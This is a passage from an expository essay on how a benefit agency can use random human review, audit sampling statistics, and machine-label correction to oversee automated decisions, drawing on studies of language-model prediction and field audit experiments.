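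The procedure takes human time, and it can take it at a bad moment. In Christiano's loop the panel can take three months because nothing waits for it, but here the decision stops until someone answers. The scheme partly remedies this by looking ahead for questions that are likely to make the predictors disagree and asking them early, using a search too weak to produce the bizarre ones. An agency also couldn't fix its workload in advance, as it can with a lottery, because a change in the law might make the predictors disagree about 50,000 claims in the same week.

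Researchers call this "knows what it knows" learning, because the system must either predict accurately or report that it can't. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* illustrates it with 100 experts, at least one of them good. If all the experts who have done well so far give nearly the same probability, the system uses it. Otherwise it consults a human. Experts who are repeatedly wrong lose their influence. It is hard to prove that such learning works for anything much more complicated than a short list of experts or a simple linear formula.

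*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gets further by making the system cautious. The system keeps a set of plausible models of the human and takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose two models of Ines remain plausible. One gives a 90 percent chance that she grants a claim and a 10 percent chance that she refuses it, while the other gives 60 and 40 percent. The system then grants the claim with a probability of 60 percent, refuses it with a probability of 10 percent, and hands the decision to Ines the remaining 30 percent of the time. As the models converge, the chance of consulting her shrinks.

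They prove that consultations become rare over time, and that the system is unlikely to cause an event that would have been very unlikely with the human in charge throughout. In a toy example, the system learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency by imitating an employee, starting with about half a million possible models of her. It consulted her about 487 times on average over 32,768 time steps, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

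Both the proof and the toy example assume that the list includes a correct model of the human from the start, but nobody can guarantee this for Ines. If every model on the list makes the same wrong prediction about how she treats foster carers, the system will not consult her about them.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) used language models to predict which of two AI-written texts people would prefer. They had a model imitate five different annotators, with five example judgements from each, and treated disagreement among the imitations as a sign of doubt. If a cheap model was too unsure, the question went to a stronger one. If the strongest was still unsure, the system gave no answer.

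The method answered 79 percent of the questions about one set of chatbot conversations, and its answers matched human preferences more than 80 percent of the time. When Jung and colleagues required 90 percent agreement on a set of summaries, it answered only 56 percent of the questions. If benefit claims were like those summaries, about 440,000 claims a year would go to officers. If each claim took half an hour, the agency would need more than 130 officers to handle them. People would still disagree with up to a tenth of the decisions the software made alone.

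Random review is still necessary with this method. Jung and colleagues used 500 cases that people had already judged to set the threshold for "too unsure", and their guarantee holds only if those cases come from the same population as the new ones. A random sample would provide such cases. It would also include claims on which all the predictors agree, which are the only claims where people could find the predictors' shared mistakes.

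### How well do language models predict people?

A predictor that is right most of the time may not be good enough for an agency. The agency's current software decides 3 percent of cases wrongly. Replacing the software's decisions with predictions of a panel's verdict makes sense only if the predictions would be wrong in fewer than 3 percent of cases, assuming the panel itself is right.

Recent studies report nothing close to this, although their tasks were different and often had no correct answer. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) compared language models with people who had to allow or deny access permissions. In one set of tasks, the models agreed with the majority 75 to 89 percent of the time. They always agreed when the permission was essential, but when it was not, different models had different biases. At 89 percent agreement, an agency would depart from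 the panel's view in 110,000 claims a year, more than three times the 30,000 it gets wrong now.

*Prompting from the bench* (2025) is closer to what a benefit officer does, because it tested whether language models can predict how ordinary people read a legal text, in this case whether they thought something was "covered". GPT-4 matched people best. Its answers could be used to predict the majority's view 83 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always guessing "covered". But even the 83 percent assumed that the researchers knew exactly how to translate the model's probabilities into human votes, and they called such models unreliable predictors of human judgement.

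Predicting a particular person is harder than predicting a majority. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins" of real people by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and compared each person with their twin. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, the same model without personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only about 0.2. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall than GPT-4.1.

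An agency may want to predict what a good panel would decide, and not care whether the software can tell Ines from her colleague. Some of Peng and colleagues' other findings are more worrying for that purpose. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 94 percent of the outcomes, so simulated officers may agree when real officers would disagree. The twins' answers were also more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education, and more favorable to hiring by algorithm than the answers of the people they represented. If simulated benefit officers had the same bias, they would approve of the software too readily.

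*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) provides the most direct warning about consultation on disagreement. The study used an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes their mind. Eight language models judged whether a given reply had changed the poster's mind. Half of the replies had, and the models were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, little better than chance. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.178.

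The models agreed with each other much more than with the people. They tended to favour replies that stayed close to the original post, while people were more often persuaded by new material. A system that consulted a human only when these models disagreed would have missed many of their errors. The task was hard, though, because an unacknowledged reply may have gone unread. People might also be bad at predicting which replies change a stranger's mind, so the result doesn't show that models are worse at this than a human colleague.

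Models can also react strongly to details that hardly affect people. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), between 36 and 42 percent of human participants endorsed the "Bayesian" judgement rather than the "egalitarian" one, whichever of three professions the scenario mentioned. Claude endorsed it in 61 percent of trials about a firefighter, 1 percent about a construction worker and none about a butcher. GPT-4o endorsed it in 44 percent of trials about the construction worker and none about the firefighter. A predictor that behaved like this could treat two claimants differently because of their jobs when the panel it imitates would treat them alike.

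*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) similarly found that the effects of context on choices vary widely between models, and that the most advanced models in its sample were the most sensitive to context. It suggests that the models may be inferring what the user believes and adjusting their choices to match. It also acknowledges that models have become better at predicting human behaviour. But a model that correctly predicts the panel's answers on familiar claims may reach them differently from the panel, so its predictions can be wrong when the claims change.

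### Predicting the reviewer's biases

Even a system that predicts a reviewer accurately will copy her biases. If Ines is slightly harsher towards claimants with foreign names, this affects some of the 10,000 claims she reads. A system that predicted her perfectly would be equally harsh towards such claimants across all one million claims, and measuring how often it agreed with her would not reveal the bias.

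Evidence is mixed on whether current models copy such biases. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) found that models predicted individuals' choices, including biased ones, more accurately when given an earlier conversation with the person as well as demographic details. But when a prompt mentioned cognitive biases and told the models to act like humans, their choices matched those in the human experiments on only 58 percent of the problems. Peng and colleagues' twins were often too rational. They did not reproduce some well-known human inconsistencies in new experiments, yet they showed a strong bias towards default options in a classic experiment that was probably in their training data.

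A prediction that makes Ines too rational might lead to kinder decisions for claimants than she would make herself, but the agency could no longer say that it was applying her judgement and would have to find out what it was applying instead. Christiano's long deliberation may help with biases that come from haste, but it won't remove a prejudice that the whole panel shares. The agency could hide names and addresses from the panel, and then have the software predict the verdict the panel would reach without seeing them.

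## How many decisions must humans check, and what can the sample show?

The imaginary agency draws 10,000 of its 1,000,000 claims a year for human review. A few hundred reviews can be enough to show that the overall error rate is low, but even 10,000 will probably miss a fault that affects only twenty people.

### The chance of catching a fault

Take a fault that causes k wrong decisions a year. An officer catches a given one only if the lottery draws that claim, which has probability p, and she then notices the error, which has probability d. She therefore misses it with probability 1 − pd. If the draws are independent, the chance that review misses all k is (1 − pd) multiplied by itself k times, and the chance that it catches at least one is

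1 − (1 − pd)^k.

Suppose the software misreads the wage records of one small employer and wrongly refuses 20 of its workers. With p at 1 percent and a perfect reviewer, the chance of catching at least one of these refusals is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent. The table gives the chance for larger faults and weaker reviewers, with p still at 1 percent.

| Wrong decisions a year from the fault | d = 100% | d = 80% | d = 40% |
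|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 15% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 55% | 33% |
| 300 | 95% | 91% | 70% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% |

To have a 95 percent chance of catching the 20-person fault, the agency would have to raise p to about 14 percent, even with perfect reviewers. That means 140,000 reviews, which would take more than forty officers at half an hour per claim.

Catching one wrong refusal also doesn't reveal its cause. A single misread wage record looks like an accident, so the officer may need to see a second one from the same employer before she suspects a pattern. For a fault with 300 victims, perfect reviewers have about an 80 percent chance of seeing at least two of them.

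### What a clean sample shows

Now suppose that officers review n randomly drawn claims and find nothing wrong. The software may still make mistakes, so the agency wants to know the highest error rate that could plausibly have produced a clean sample. If the true error rate is e, each review finds an error with probability ed, and all n reviews come back clean with probability (1 − ed)^n. That probability falls to 5 percent when ed is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is therefore about

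3 / (nd).

If a perfect reviewer finds no errors in 300 decisions, the upper bound on the error rate is 1 percent. If the true rate were higher, 300 clean reviews in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. If the reviewer catches only 40 percent of errors (d = 0.4), the bound rises to 2.5 percent, which at this agency would allow 25,000 wrong decisions a year instead of 10,000. An officer like Ruth, who approves each refusal in two seconds, might notice one error in a hundred, in which case 300 clean reviews are compatible with any error rate.

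This formula does not include the total number of claims. An agency with ten million claims learns as much from 300 random reviews as one with a million, so a quota set as a percentage gives large agencies far more precision than small ones. For its latest estimates, the Department for Work and Pensions, Britain's largest benefit agency, reviewed 13,043 claims, about 0.05 percent of those in payment, according to its *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026).

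Most samples do contain errors. If 3 percent of the imaginary agency's decisions are wrong and d is 80 percent, officers will find about 240 errors in 10,000 reviews, or 2.4 percent. Random variation in which decisions are sampled could easily move that figure by 0.3 percentage points either way. If the agency knows d, it can divide the resulting range by d to estimate a true error rate between about 2.6 and 3.4 percent.

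A much smaller sample would satisfy some official standards. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study of tax audits, quotes US guidelines from 2018 that specify a margin of error of 3 percentage points or less for the share of payments that are improper. If the agency applied that margin to its rate of wrong decisions, about 125 reviews would be enough, but it would learn only that the rate was between 0 and 6 percent.

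### Weighting marked and unmarked claims

A random sample can give some claims a higher chance of review than others. Suppose the agency has repaired its worst faults, and its software marks 100,000 claims as high risk and leaves 900,000 unmarked. The agency now reviews 10 percent of the marked claims and 0.5 percent of the unmarked ones. Officers find 500 errors in the 10,000 marked claims they examine and 9 in the 4,500 unmarked claims. For now, assume they miss no errors.

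They have found 509 errors in 14,500 reviews, a raw rate of 3.5 percent. If the agency applied that rate to all its claims, it would estimate 35,000 wrong decisions. That estimate is far too high because a marked claim was twenty times as likely to reach an officer as an unmarked one.

To correct for this, the agency counts each error 1/p times. An unmarked claim had a 1 in 200 chance of review, so each error there represents 200, and the 9 errors represent 1,800. Each error among the marked claims represents 10, so those errors represent 5,000. The total is 6,800 wrong decisions, or 0.68 percent of all claims. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) traces this kind of weighting to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

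Targeted review alone would have missed all 1,800 errors among the unmarked claims, more than a quarter of the total.

The weighted estimate is right on average. A wrong decision with review probability p enters the sample with probability p and then counts as 1/p errors, so over many possible draws it contributes an average of p × 1/p = 1. This holds even if the software marks claims for bad reasons. But p must be above zero for every claim, since no weight can make up for errors that officers never have a chance to see. The agency must also know p to calculate the weight.

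An officer who quietly swaps a thick file for a thin one changes the cases' chances of selection without any record. Rules for leaving out cases can have a similar effect. The Department for Work and Pensions drops sampled claims that meet certain criteria and usually replaces them from a reserve list. In the latest round, it reviewed 13,043 claims and dropped 2,315. For Disability Living Allowance, it reviewed 1,198 and dropped 516, mostly because other staff had recently dealt with the claim or were about to. If the dropped claims contain more errors than their replacements, the estimate will be too low.

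Real agencies face the same problem of comparing random and targeted samples. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), a study of the US tax authority, had access to about 71,900 random audits from five years and 791,900 audits of suspicious returns from 2014 alone. The study trained its models on the much smaller random set because the larger one contained only returns that the authority already had reason to doubt.

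In Britain, 20 percent of the claims examined under a targeted programme in 2024–25 were incorrect, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The estimated overpayment rate for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, was 9.7 percent, but this is a share of money rather than of claims. Treating the 20 percent from targeted checks as the rate for all claims would repeat the mistake behind the 3.5 percent figure.

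Random reviews also show whether the targeting works. In the example, 5 percent of marked claims are wrong, compared with 0.2 percent of unmarked ones, so the marks help find errors. The British department tested a fraud model in a similar way and found it about three times as effective at identifying risk as a random control group, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

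### How to divide the reviews

The agency can use its 14,500 reviews to find as many errors as possible or to measure their number as precisely as possible. The best division for measurement is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician who published it in 1934. *TS-Neyman* (2026), a paper on testing AI models, describes it as giving each group reviews in proportion to its size times the spread of outcomes within it. For yes-or-no errors at rate e, the spread is the square root of e(1 − e).

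Multiplying the 900,000 unmarked claims by their spread of about 0.045 gives about 40,200. Multiplying the 100,000 marked claims by their spread of 0.218 gives 21,800. About 65 percent of the reviews should therefore go to the unmarked group, although it has far fewer errors per claim. The table compares four ways to divide the same work, again assuming perfect reviewers. The last column shows how far the estimate of 6,800 could plausibly vary by chance.

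| Design | Unmarked claims reviewed | Marked claims reviewed | Errors found | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same probability for every claim | 13,050 | 1,450 | about 99 | ± 1,330 |
| 0.5% of unmarked, 10% of marked | 4,500 | 10,000 | about 509 | ± 1,240 |
| Neyman allocation | 9,400 | 5,100 | about 274 | ± 1,000 |
| Marked claims only | 0 | 14,500 | about 725 | No estimate possible |

Neyman allocation narrows the margin of error by a fifth compared with the agency's current design, but officers find and correct only about half as many errors. The current design looks like a sensible compromise. An agency that never intends to publish an error rate might still review a few unmarked cases to learn which errors its marks miss.

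The rule requires the spread in each group, which the agency doesn't know until it has reviewed some claims. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) estimates it from a pilot of ten cases from every group. If all ten are correct, the method adds half a correct and half an incorrect case before it computes the spread, because a spread of zero would give the group no more reviews. *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation* (2025) warns that when researchers recalculate the allocation in waves, a group whose share falls to zero in one wave never returns to the sample. A minimum review probability for every group prevents this.

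Agencies might also use the software's own confidence to estimate where human verdicts vary most and assign reviews accordingly. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) found that this improved the allocation of reviews when the machine's scores tracked the variation in human verdicts and worsened it when they didn't. For one system, people gave a positive verdict on only 77 percent of the cases in the highest-scoring group, so reviewers could still find many problems there.

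To let few errors through, the agency can keep adjusting which cases humans review. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a human reviews every case where the system's confidence is below a threshold, and spot-checks the others with a small probability. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold a good deal, because it probably represents many unseen ones, while an error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. The share of errors that escape review settles near a limit the agency has chosen. This holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but poor scores mean more reviews. Purely random selection would have to include 90 percent of all cases to let only 10 percent of errors escape.

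The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. The gap between the actual share of escaped errors and the target is at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / (number of errors),

where γ is the spot-check probability and η controls how far the threshold moves after each error. With γ at 1 percent and η at 0.05, the numerator is 120. If the software makes 30,000 errors, the gap is at most 0.4 percentage points. If it makes 100, the formula allows a gap of more than 100 percentage points and so guarantees nothing.

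### Rare disasters, small groups and sudden changes

If the software makes one disastrous decision a year, a 1 percent lottery has at most a 1 percent chance of catching it. The chance of catching at least one over a decade is about 10 percent at best. Better statistics can't help much with a single event. The remedy is to review every decision of certain kinds, especially irreversible ones. If 2,000 claims a year could lead to a household losing its home, an officer could review all of them in 1,000 hours, less than one person's working year. Those claims then have p = 1 and a weight of 1, so the overall estimate stays valid. For decisions that are serious but reversible, the agency could set p at 10 or 20 percent. Both measures depend on recognising the dangerous claims in advance.

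Small groups cause a similar difficulty. If 500 foster carers claim each year, a 1 percent lottery selects about five of them. Even if all five decisions are right and the reviewer is perfect, the error rate for foster carers could be as high as 45 percent. The Department for Work and Pensions publishes no regional estimates because it can't break its figures down to that level. An agency that wants to compare regions or ethnic groups has to plan to raise p in the smaller ones.

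The sample also reflects only the period in which the agency drew it. At 10,000 reviews a year, officers check about 190 claims a week. If a software update raised the error rate from 3 to 10 percent, reviewers who caught every error would find about 19 in the next week instead of 6, and someone would probably notice. A rise from 3 to 4 percent is much harder to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the agency needs about 2,500 reviews, which take three months, during which the software decides another 250,000 claims. If the agency raised p to 10 percent after every update, it would have enough reviews in about nine days.

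Official statistics take even longer. The British department usually finishes its reviews in October, so its estimates don't normally reflect changes in the last five months of the financial year. It publishes the estimates about seven months after the main period they cover.

### When reviewers are wrong

So far the only reviewers' mistake in these formulas has been to miss an error. Reviewers also condemn a share f of the right decisions, so the error rate they report is

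de + f(1 − e).

If the true rate is 0.68 percent, d is 80 percent and f is 1 percent, officers would report a rate of 1.5 percent, more than double the true rate. Nearly two thirds of the decisions they reported as errors would be correct. Weighting magnifies these mistakes, because each correct decision in the unmarked group that an officer wrongly calls an error adds 200 to the agency's total. If the agency knows d and f, it can correct the reported rate by subtracting f and dividing the result by d − f.

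Double review is one way to estimate d. Suppose Ines and a colleague separately examine the same 3,000 files. Ines finds 80 wrong decisions, her colleague finds 75, and 60 are on both lists. Ines caught 60 of her colleague's 75, so her detection rate is about 80 percent. Her colleague caught 60 of Ines's 80, or 75 percent. The files then contain about 100 errors (80 × 75 / 60), and the two officers missed about five of them.

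This calculation works only if both officers are right about the errors they report, and if an error one of them misses is no harder than usual for the other to find. If both work from a file that leaves out a claimant's second job, both will miss the resulting error, and the calculation will overstate their detection rates. Seeded test cases, which have known answers, avoid that problem, but only if the agency makes their errors as hard to find as real ones.

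Officers may also disagree because the rule is unclear. A third officer's vote can settle the case, but it doesn't make the answer correct. Kim treats human ratings as the standard for machines, and says this is reasonable when disagreement is just measurement noise but less so when the thing being measured is ambiguous. In ambiguous cases, the agency would do better to publish the rate of disagreement along with the error rate.

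A sample's results also depend on what officers count as an error. When a British claimant fails to supply evidence for a review and loses the benefit, the Department for Work and Pensions assumes fraud. It now checks Universal Credit claimants who return to the benefit, and removes the assumed fraud if they provide the evidence. This change in method lowered its estimate of Universal Credit fraud for 2024–25 by £130 million.

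Reviewers' mistakes also weaken the guarantees of more elaborate designs. Gibbs and colleagues, for example, assume that the reviewer is always right. If their method lets 10 percent of errors escape review and reviewers miss 20 percent of the errors they do examine, 28 percent of all errors get through.

### Cases whose outcome nobody sees

Some decisions prevent anyone from finding out whether they were right. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses this example to explain the "selective labels" problem, in which earlier decisions determine whose outcomes anyone can observe. An older version of the problem comes from medicine, where doctors tend to order a definitive test only for patients who already look ill. *Target Recoverability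 under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a 1983 study by Begg and Greenes that showed how this distorts estimates of a diagnosis's accuracy.

A system that learns only from the cases it accepted can become more confident without good reason. In a simple mathematical example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the model accepts only one type of applicant, and all of them turn out well. The most extreme version of the model then fits the data best, because the data leave out the rejected applicants, whose outcomes might have contradicted it.

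Benefit claims are easier to review in one respect, because whether a refusal followed the rules depends mostly on facts that an officer can still check, such as wages and rent. Random review can therefore measure wrongful refusals if refused claims are in the draw. The Department for Work and Pensions samples only claims in payment, so refused claims have no chance of being reviewed. To judge how much this matters, the department calculated how much underpayments would rise if refusals had various error rates. If refusals of Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, were wrong as often as other decisions about that benefit, underpayments would rise by £8.4 million. In the extreme case, where every refused claimant appealed and won as often as those who appeal now, they would rise by £304.8 million.

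The department considers the extreme case implausible and concludes that it need not adjust its estimates. That may be fair for the national accounts, because even £304.8 million would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the overall underpayment rate. But the lower figure uses an error rate measured among people who were receiving money, and the sample provides no way to check whether that rate applies to refused claims. A claimant who is wrongly refused loses the whole benefit. Randomly reviewing a few hundred refused claims would provide a direct estimate of how often this happens.

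Review can't show what would have happened under a different decision. If the agency refuses a training grant because its software predicts that the applicant will drop out, an officer can check the file but can't observe whether the applicant would have finished the course. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that in such settings, researchers can generally narrow the answer only to a range if a judge or officer acted on information missing from the records. They can get a definite estimate if, among people with the same recorded data, the decision was as good as random and everyone had some chance of either result. The agency could create those conditions by giving grants to a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, though it would then pay for some courses that people don't finish.

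A second approach uses differences between officers. If applicants are assigned to officers at random, and one officer grants 90 percent of applications while another grants 70 percent, the outcomes of those the lenient officer approved provide evidence about people whom the stricter one would have refused. A third approach is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose treatment determined whether doctors could observe a recovery. It evaluates a model separately on patients whose outcomes are known and on patients for whom it has only the experts' guesses. This is wise because an expert who shares the original doctor's pessimism will also predict a poor outcome, even if the prediction is wrong.

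### Adding machine labels to human ones

Language models can now examine a million files at little cost, but their verdicts may be biased. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, uses a small human sample to measure and remove that bias. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, describe the basic estimate as the sum of two parts:

(average machine verdict on all cases) + (average of human verdict minus machine verdict on the reviewed cases).

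Suppose a second program checks all the agency's decisions and flags 5.0 percent of them as wrong. In a random sample, it flags 5.1 percent, while officers who examine the same files find 3.1 percent wrong. The program therefore overstates the error rate by 2.0 percentage points, and subtracting this from 5.0 percent gives a corrected estimate of 3.0 percent for all decisions. Survey statisticians have long used this calculation, which they call the "difference estimator".

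If the sample is random, the estimate is right on average even when the program is badly biased. Its precision depends on how well the program predicts the officers' verdicts. When the program and the officers mostly agree, the gap between their verdicts varies less from claim to claim than the verdicts themselves, so measuring it takes fewer human reviews. But if the program is bad enough, adding its verdicts can make the estimate less precise. A common refinement is to multiply the program's verdicts by a number λ between 0 and 1, which is set near 0 when those verdicts are useless. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ.

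Kim works out how many human reviews such a design needs. Let n* be the number that would be enough without the machine, N the number of cases the machine rates, and R² a measure from 0 to 1 of how well its ratings predict the human ones. The review probability p then has to satisfy

N / n* = 1 + (1 − R²)(1 − p) / p.

In Kim's main example, a study needs the precision of 200 human reviews, the machine rates 2,000 cases, and R² is 0.70. The left side is 10, so p is 1/31 and 65 human reviews are enough. More machine ratings would hardly help, because the number of human reviews can't fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60.

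With the same R², the benefit agency could get the precision of 10,000 reviews from about 3,000. But such a high R² is hard to reach when errors are rare. Suppose 3 percent of decisions are wrong, and the checking program catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the correct ones. Even with a checker this good, R² is only about 0.56, and the agency needs roughly 4,450 human reviews. If the program wrongly flags 5 percent of correct decisions, R² drops to 0.24 and the agency needs about 7,600 reviews. Software that approves all its own decisions doesn't reduce the number of human reviews needed, because its verdict never varies.

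The agency must estimate R² from a pilot before using the formula, and if the estimate is too high, the agency will plan too few reviews. Kim also considers giving more human reviews to the kinds of cases the machine predicts badly. This reduces the human work by up to 12.9 percent when R² is 0.8 in one group of cases and 0.1 in the other, but by just over 2 percent when the values are 0.6 and 0.3.

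An agency that follows Christiano's plan and trains software to predict its officers' decisions should avoid using the same reviews both to train the software and to correct its estimate. Song and colleagues call this "double-dipping". The software looks more accurate on files it has learned from, so the margin of error comes out too narrow. The agency can keep separate files for training and correction, or it can split the reviews into several parts and test each part with software trained only on the others.

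None of this helps if human verdicts are missing for reasons connected with the errors. If claimants who work secretly are the least likely to answer an officer's call, and the agency leaves unanswered cases out of its sample, it will underestimate the error rate. Song and colleagues found that under such conditions, estimates were biased whether they came from human labels alone or from the combined methods. More machine ratings would make the estimate look more precise without removing the bias.

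## How does the chance of review change behaviour?

The sampling calculations treated the number of wrong decisions as fixed, even if officers examine more claims. But some errors happen because a person or agency expects not to be caught, and a high enough chance of being checked may change how they act. For example, a claimant might leave a second job off the form, a reviewer might approve a file without opening it, or an agency might review so few claims that nobody learns how bad its software is.

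### When does a lie stop paying?

Suppose a claimant gains g by misreporting her income. If an officer detects the lie, she loses the gain and also pays a penalty, F. The lottery draws her claim with probability p and the officer then notices the lie with probability d, so on average the lie earns her

(1 − pd) × g − pd × F.

Lying therefore stops paying when

pd > g / (g + F).

If a lie gains $1,000 and the penalty is $4,000, the chance of detection has to exceed 20 percent to make lying unprofitable on average. If the agency reviews 2 percent of claims and officers notice half the lies in them, the chance of detection is 1 percent. The penalty would then have to exceed $99,000, or 99 times the gain.

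Few people on benefits could pay $99,000, so the threat would be partly empty. It would also be dangerous for honest claimants. At 2 percent the agency reviews 20,000 claims a year, and if officers mistake an honest error for a lie in one of every hundred, about 200 households a year would wrongly face a ruinous fine. Other people with irregular wages might hear of this and not apply. A small lottery of all claimants is a good way to measure fraud, but it can't deter a claimant who knows p and does this calculation.

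The agency can deter more lying with the same number of reviews by aiming them at people who had a reason to lie. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2021), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, study people who misreport facts to a scoring program. If the program helps everyone above a fixed score, the best policy is to give everyone who could have gained from lying the same chance of being audited.

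Suppose 40,000 of the million claims qualify only because of an answer that no record confirms, such as the rent a claimant pays to a cousin. Spreading 10,000 reviews over those claims gives p = 25 percent. With d at 80 percent, the chance of detection reaches the 20 percent threshold, whereas the same reviews spread over all claims would give 0.8 percent. The agency should still review a random sample of the other 960,000, because it may be wrong about who stands to gain.

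### Audits in Indonesia and Denmark

The formula relies on the strong assumption that people know the odds and respond to them. Two large field experiments tested how people respond to audits in practice.

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with government money (typically around $8,800). Ordinarily, a village project had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. Olken randomly chose some of the villages to be told, after the money was awarded but before building began, that auditors would certainly come. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

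To measure theft independently of the auditors, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and worked out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Olken built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost without theft. He compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent.

In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7 percent of the reported spending on the main road items was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages that expected an audit. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6 times in 100 if audits had no effect. Including culverts and other side projects made the evidence somewhat stronger, and estimates of the reduction ranged from about 5 to 9 percentage points across analyses. The prospect of an audit seems to have caused the reduction, because villages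 that auditors visited during construction did no better than those only told to expect a visit afterwards.

Even when an audit was certain, about a fifth of the money was still unaccounted for. Auditors reported problems in 90 percent of the villages they visited, but these were mostly procedural, such as a missing receipt or a tender that broke the rules, and would not have led to a conviction. Prosecutions of village officials were rare anyway. In the formula, p was 100 percent, but the chance of proving theft and the penalty were both low. The audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken estimates that only about 6 percent of the money went missing in those villages.

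Some officials also seem to have switched to a benefit that the auditors didn't examine. Audits increased the number of project jobs that went to officials' relatives, though Olken notes that an official who wanted a better road might also have hired relatives because he trusted them. Similarly, a benefit agency that checks wages closely but never checks rent should expect more false claims about rent.

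Olken compared a certain audit with a 4 percent chance of one, which doesn't show what a 10 or 20 percent chance would have achieved. The Danish evidence is closer to random review. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately left the others unaudited. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

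Evasion depended heavily on whether the authority could check a figure. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* gives evasion rates of 0.3 percent for income that a third party, such as an employer, also reports to the authority, and 37 percent for income that only the taxpayer reports. Since third parties report 95 percent of all income, Danes evade little tax overall. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, attributes the low overall evasion more to the difficulty of cheating than to moral reluctance. The comparison alone can't establish this, because people with a lot of self-reported income may differ from employees in other ways. The rates also exclude any evasion the auditors failed to find.

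In the working-paper version of their study, Kleven and colleagues (2010) report that audited taxpayers declared substantially more self-reported income the next year. They infer that an audit makes people think another is more likely. Letters stating a probability of audit also raised self-reported income, and the effect was larger when the stated probability was higher.

For a benefit agency, this suggests reviewing few of the wages that employers already report and many of the facts that only the claimant can supply. If people respond to the stated chance of review, a letter announcing a 50 percent chance should work well, but a letter announcing 1 percent might reassure a claimant who had expected a higher one. An agency that can't afford many reviews may therefore deter more people by being vague about the chance, though this may only work until someone asks for the figure.

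### The agency also responds

The agency adjusts its behaviour too. If review makes lying rare, officers find few false claims, and a manager with a tight budget will wonder why the agency pays for so many reviews. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game.

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, set out a simple version. The table below applies it to the agency. A review costs $100 and exposes any lie, and each exposed lie is worth $1,000 to the agency. The claimant's gain and penalty are the same as before.

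| | The agency reviews the claim | The agency doesn't review it |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant lies | Claimant loses $4,000, agency gains $900 | Claimant gains $1,000, agency gets nothing |
| The claimant is honest | Claimant gains nothing, agency loses $100 | Neither gains or loses |

If the agency reviews more than 20 percent of claims, nobody lies. But then every review wastes $100, so the agency cuts back. Once it reviews fewer than 20 percent, everyone lies, and the agency wants to review everything. The only stable outcome is for the agency to review 20 percent of claims and for claimants to lie 10 percent of the time. Neither side then gains by changing course, because lying breaks even at that review rate, and so does a $100 review with a one-in-ten chance of finding $1,000.

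If the penalty rises from $4,000 to $9,000, lying breaks even at a review rate of 10 percent, so the agency halves its reviews. The share of liars stays at 10 percent because it depends only on what a review costs the agency and what the agency gains from exposing a lie.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, derived this result for speeding drivers and traffic police. He thought that criminologists and economists had wrongly treated the chance of being caught as fixed, like the chance of rain, when the police react to drivers' plans. He compared them to Robinson Crusoe behaving as if he were alone on his island. Tsebelis concluded that neither heavier fines nor rewards for good behaviour would change how often people offend in the long run, though both would let the police patrol less. To reduce offences, a government has to change the incentives of the police.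 At the benefit agency, for example, halving the cost of a review to $50 would halve the share of liars to 5 percent.

He supported this with a 1978 review of research, which found no rigorous confirmation that penalties deter crime. That is weak support, because noisy data would give the same impression even if penalties deterred crime moderately well.

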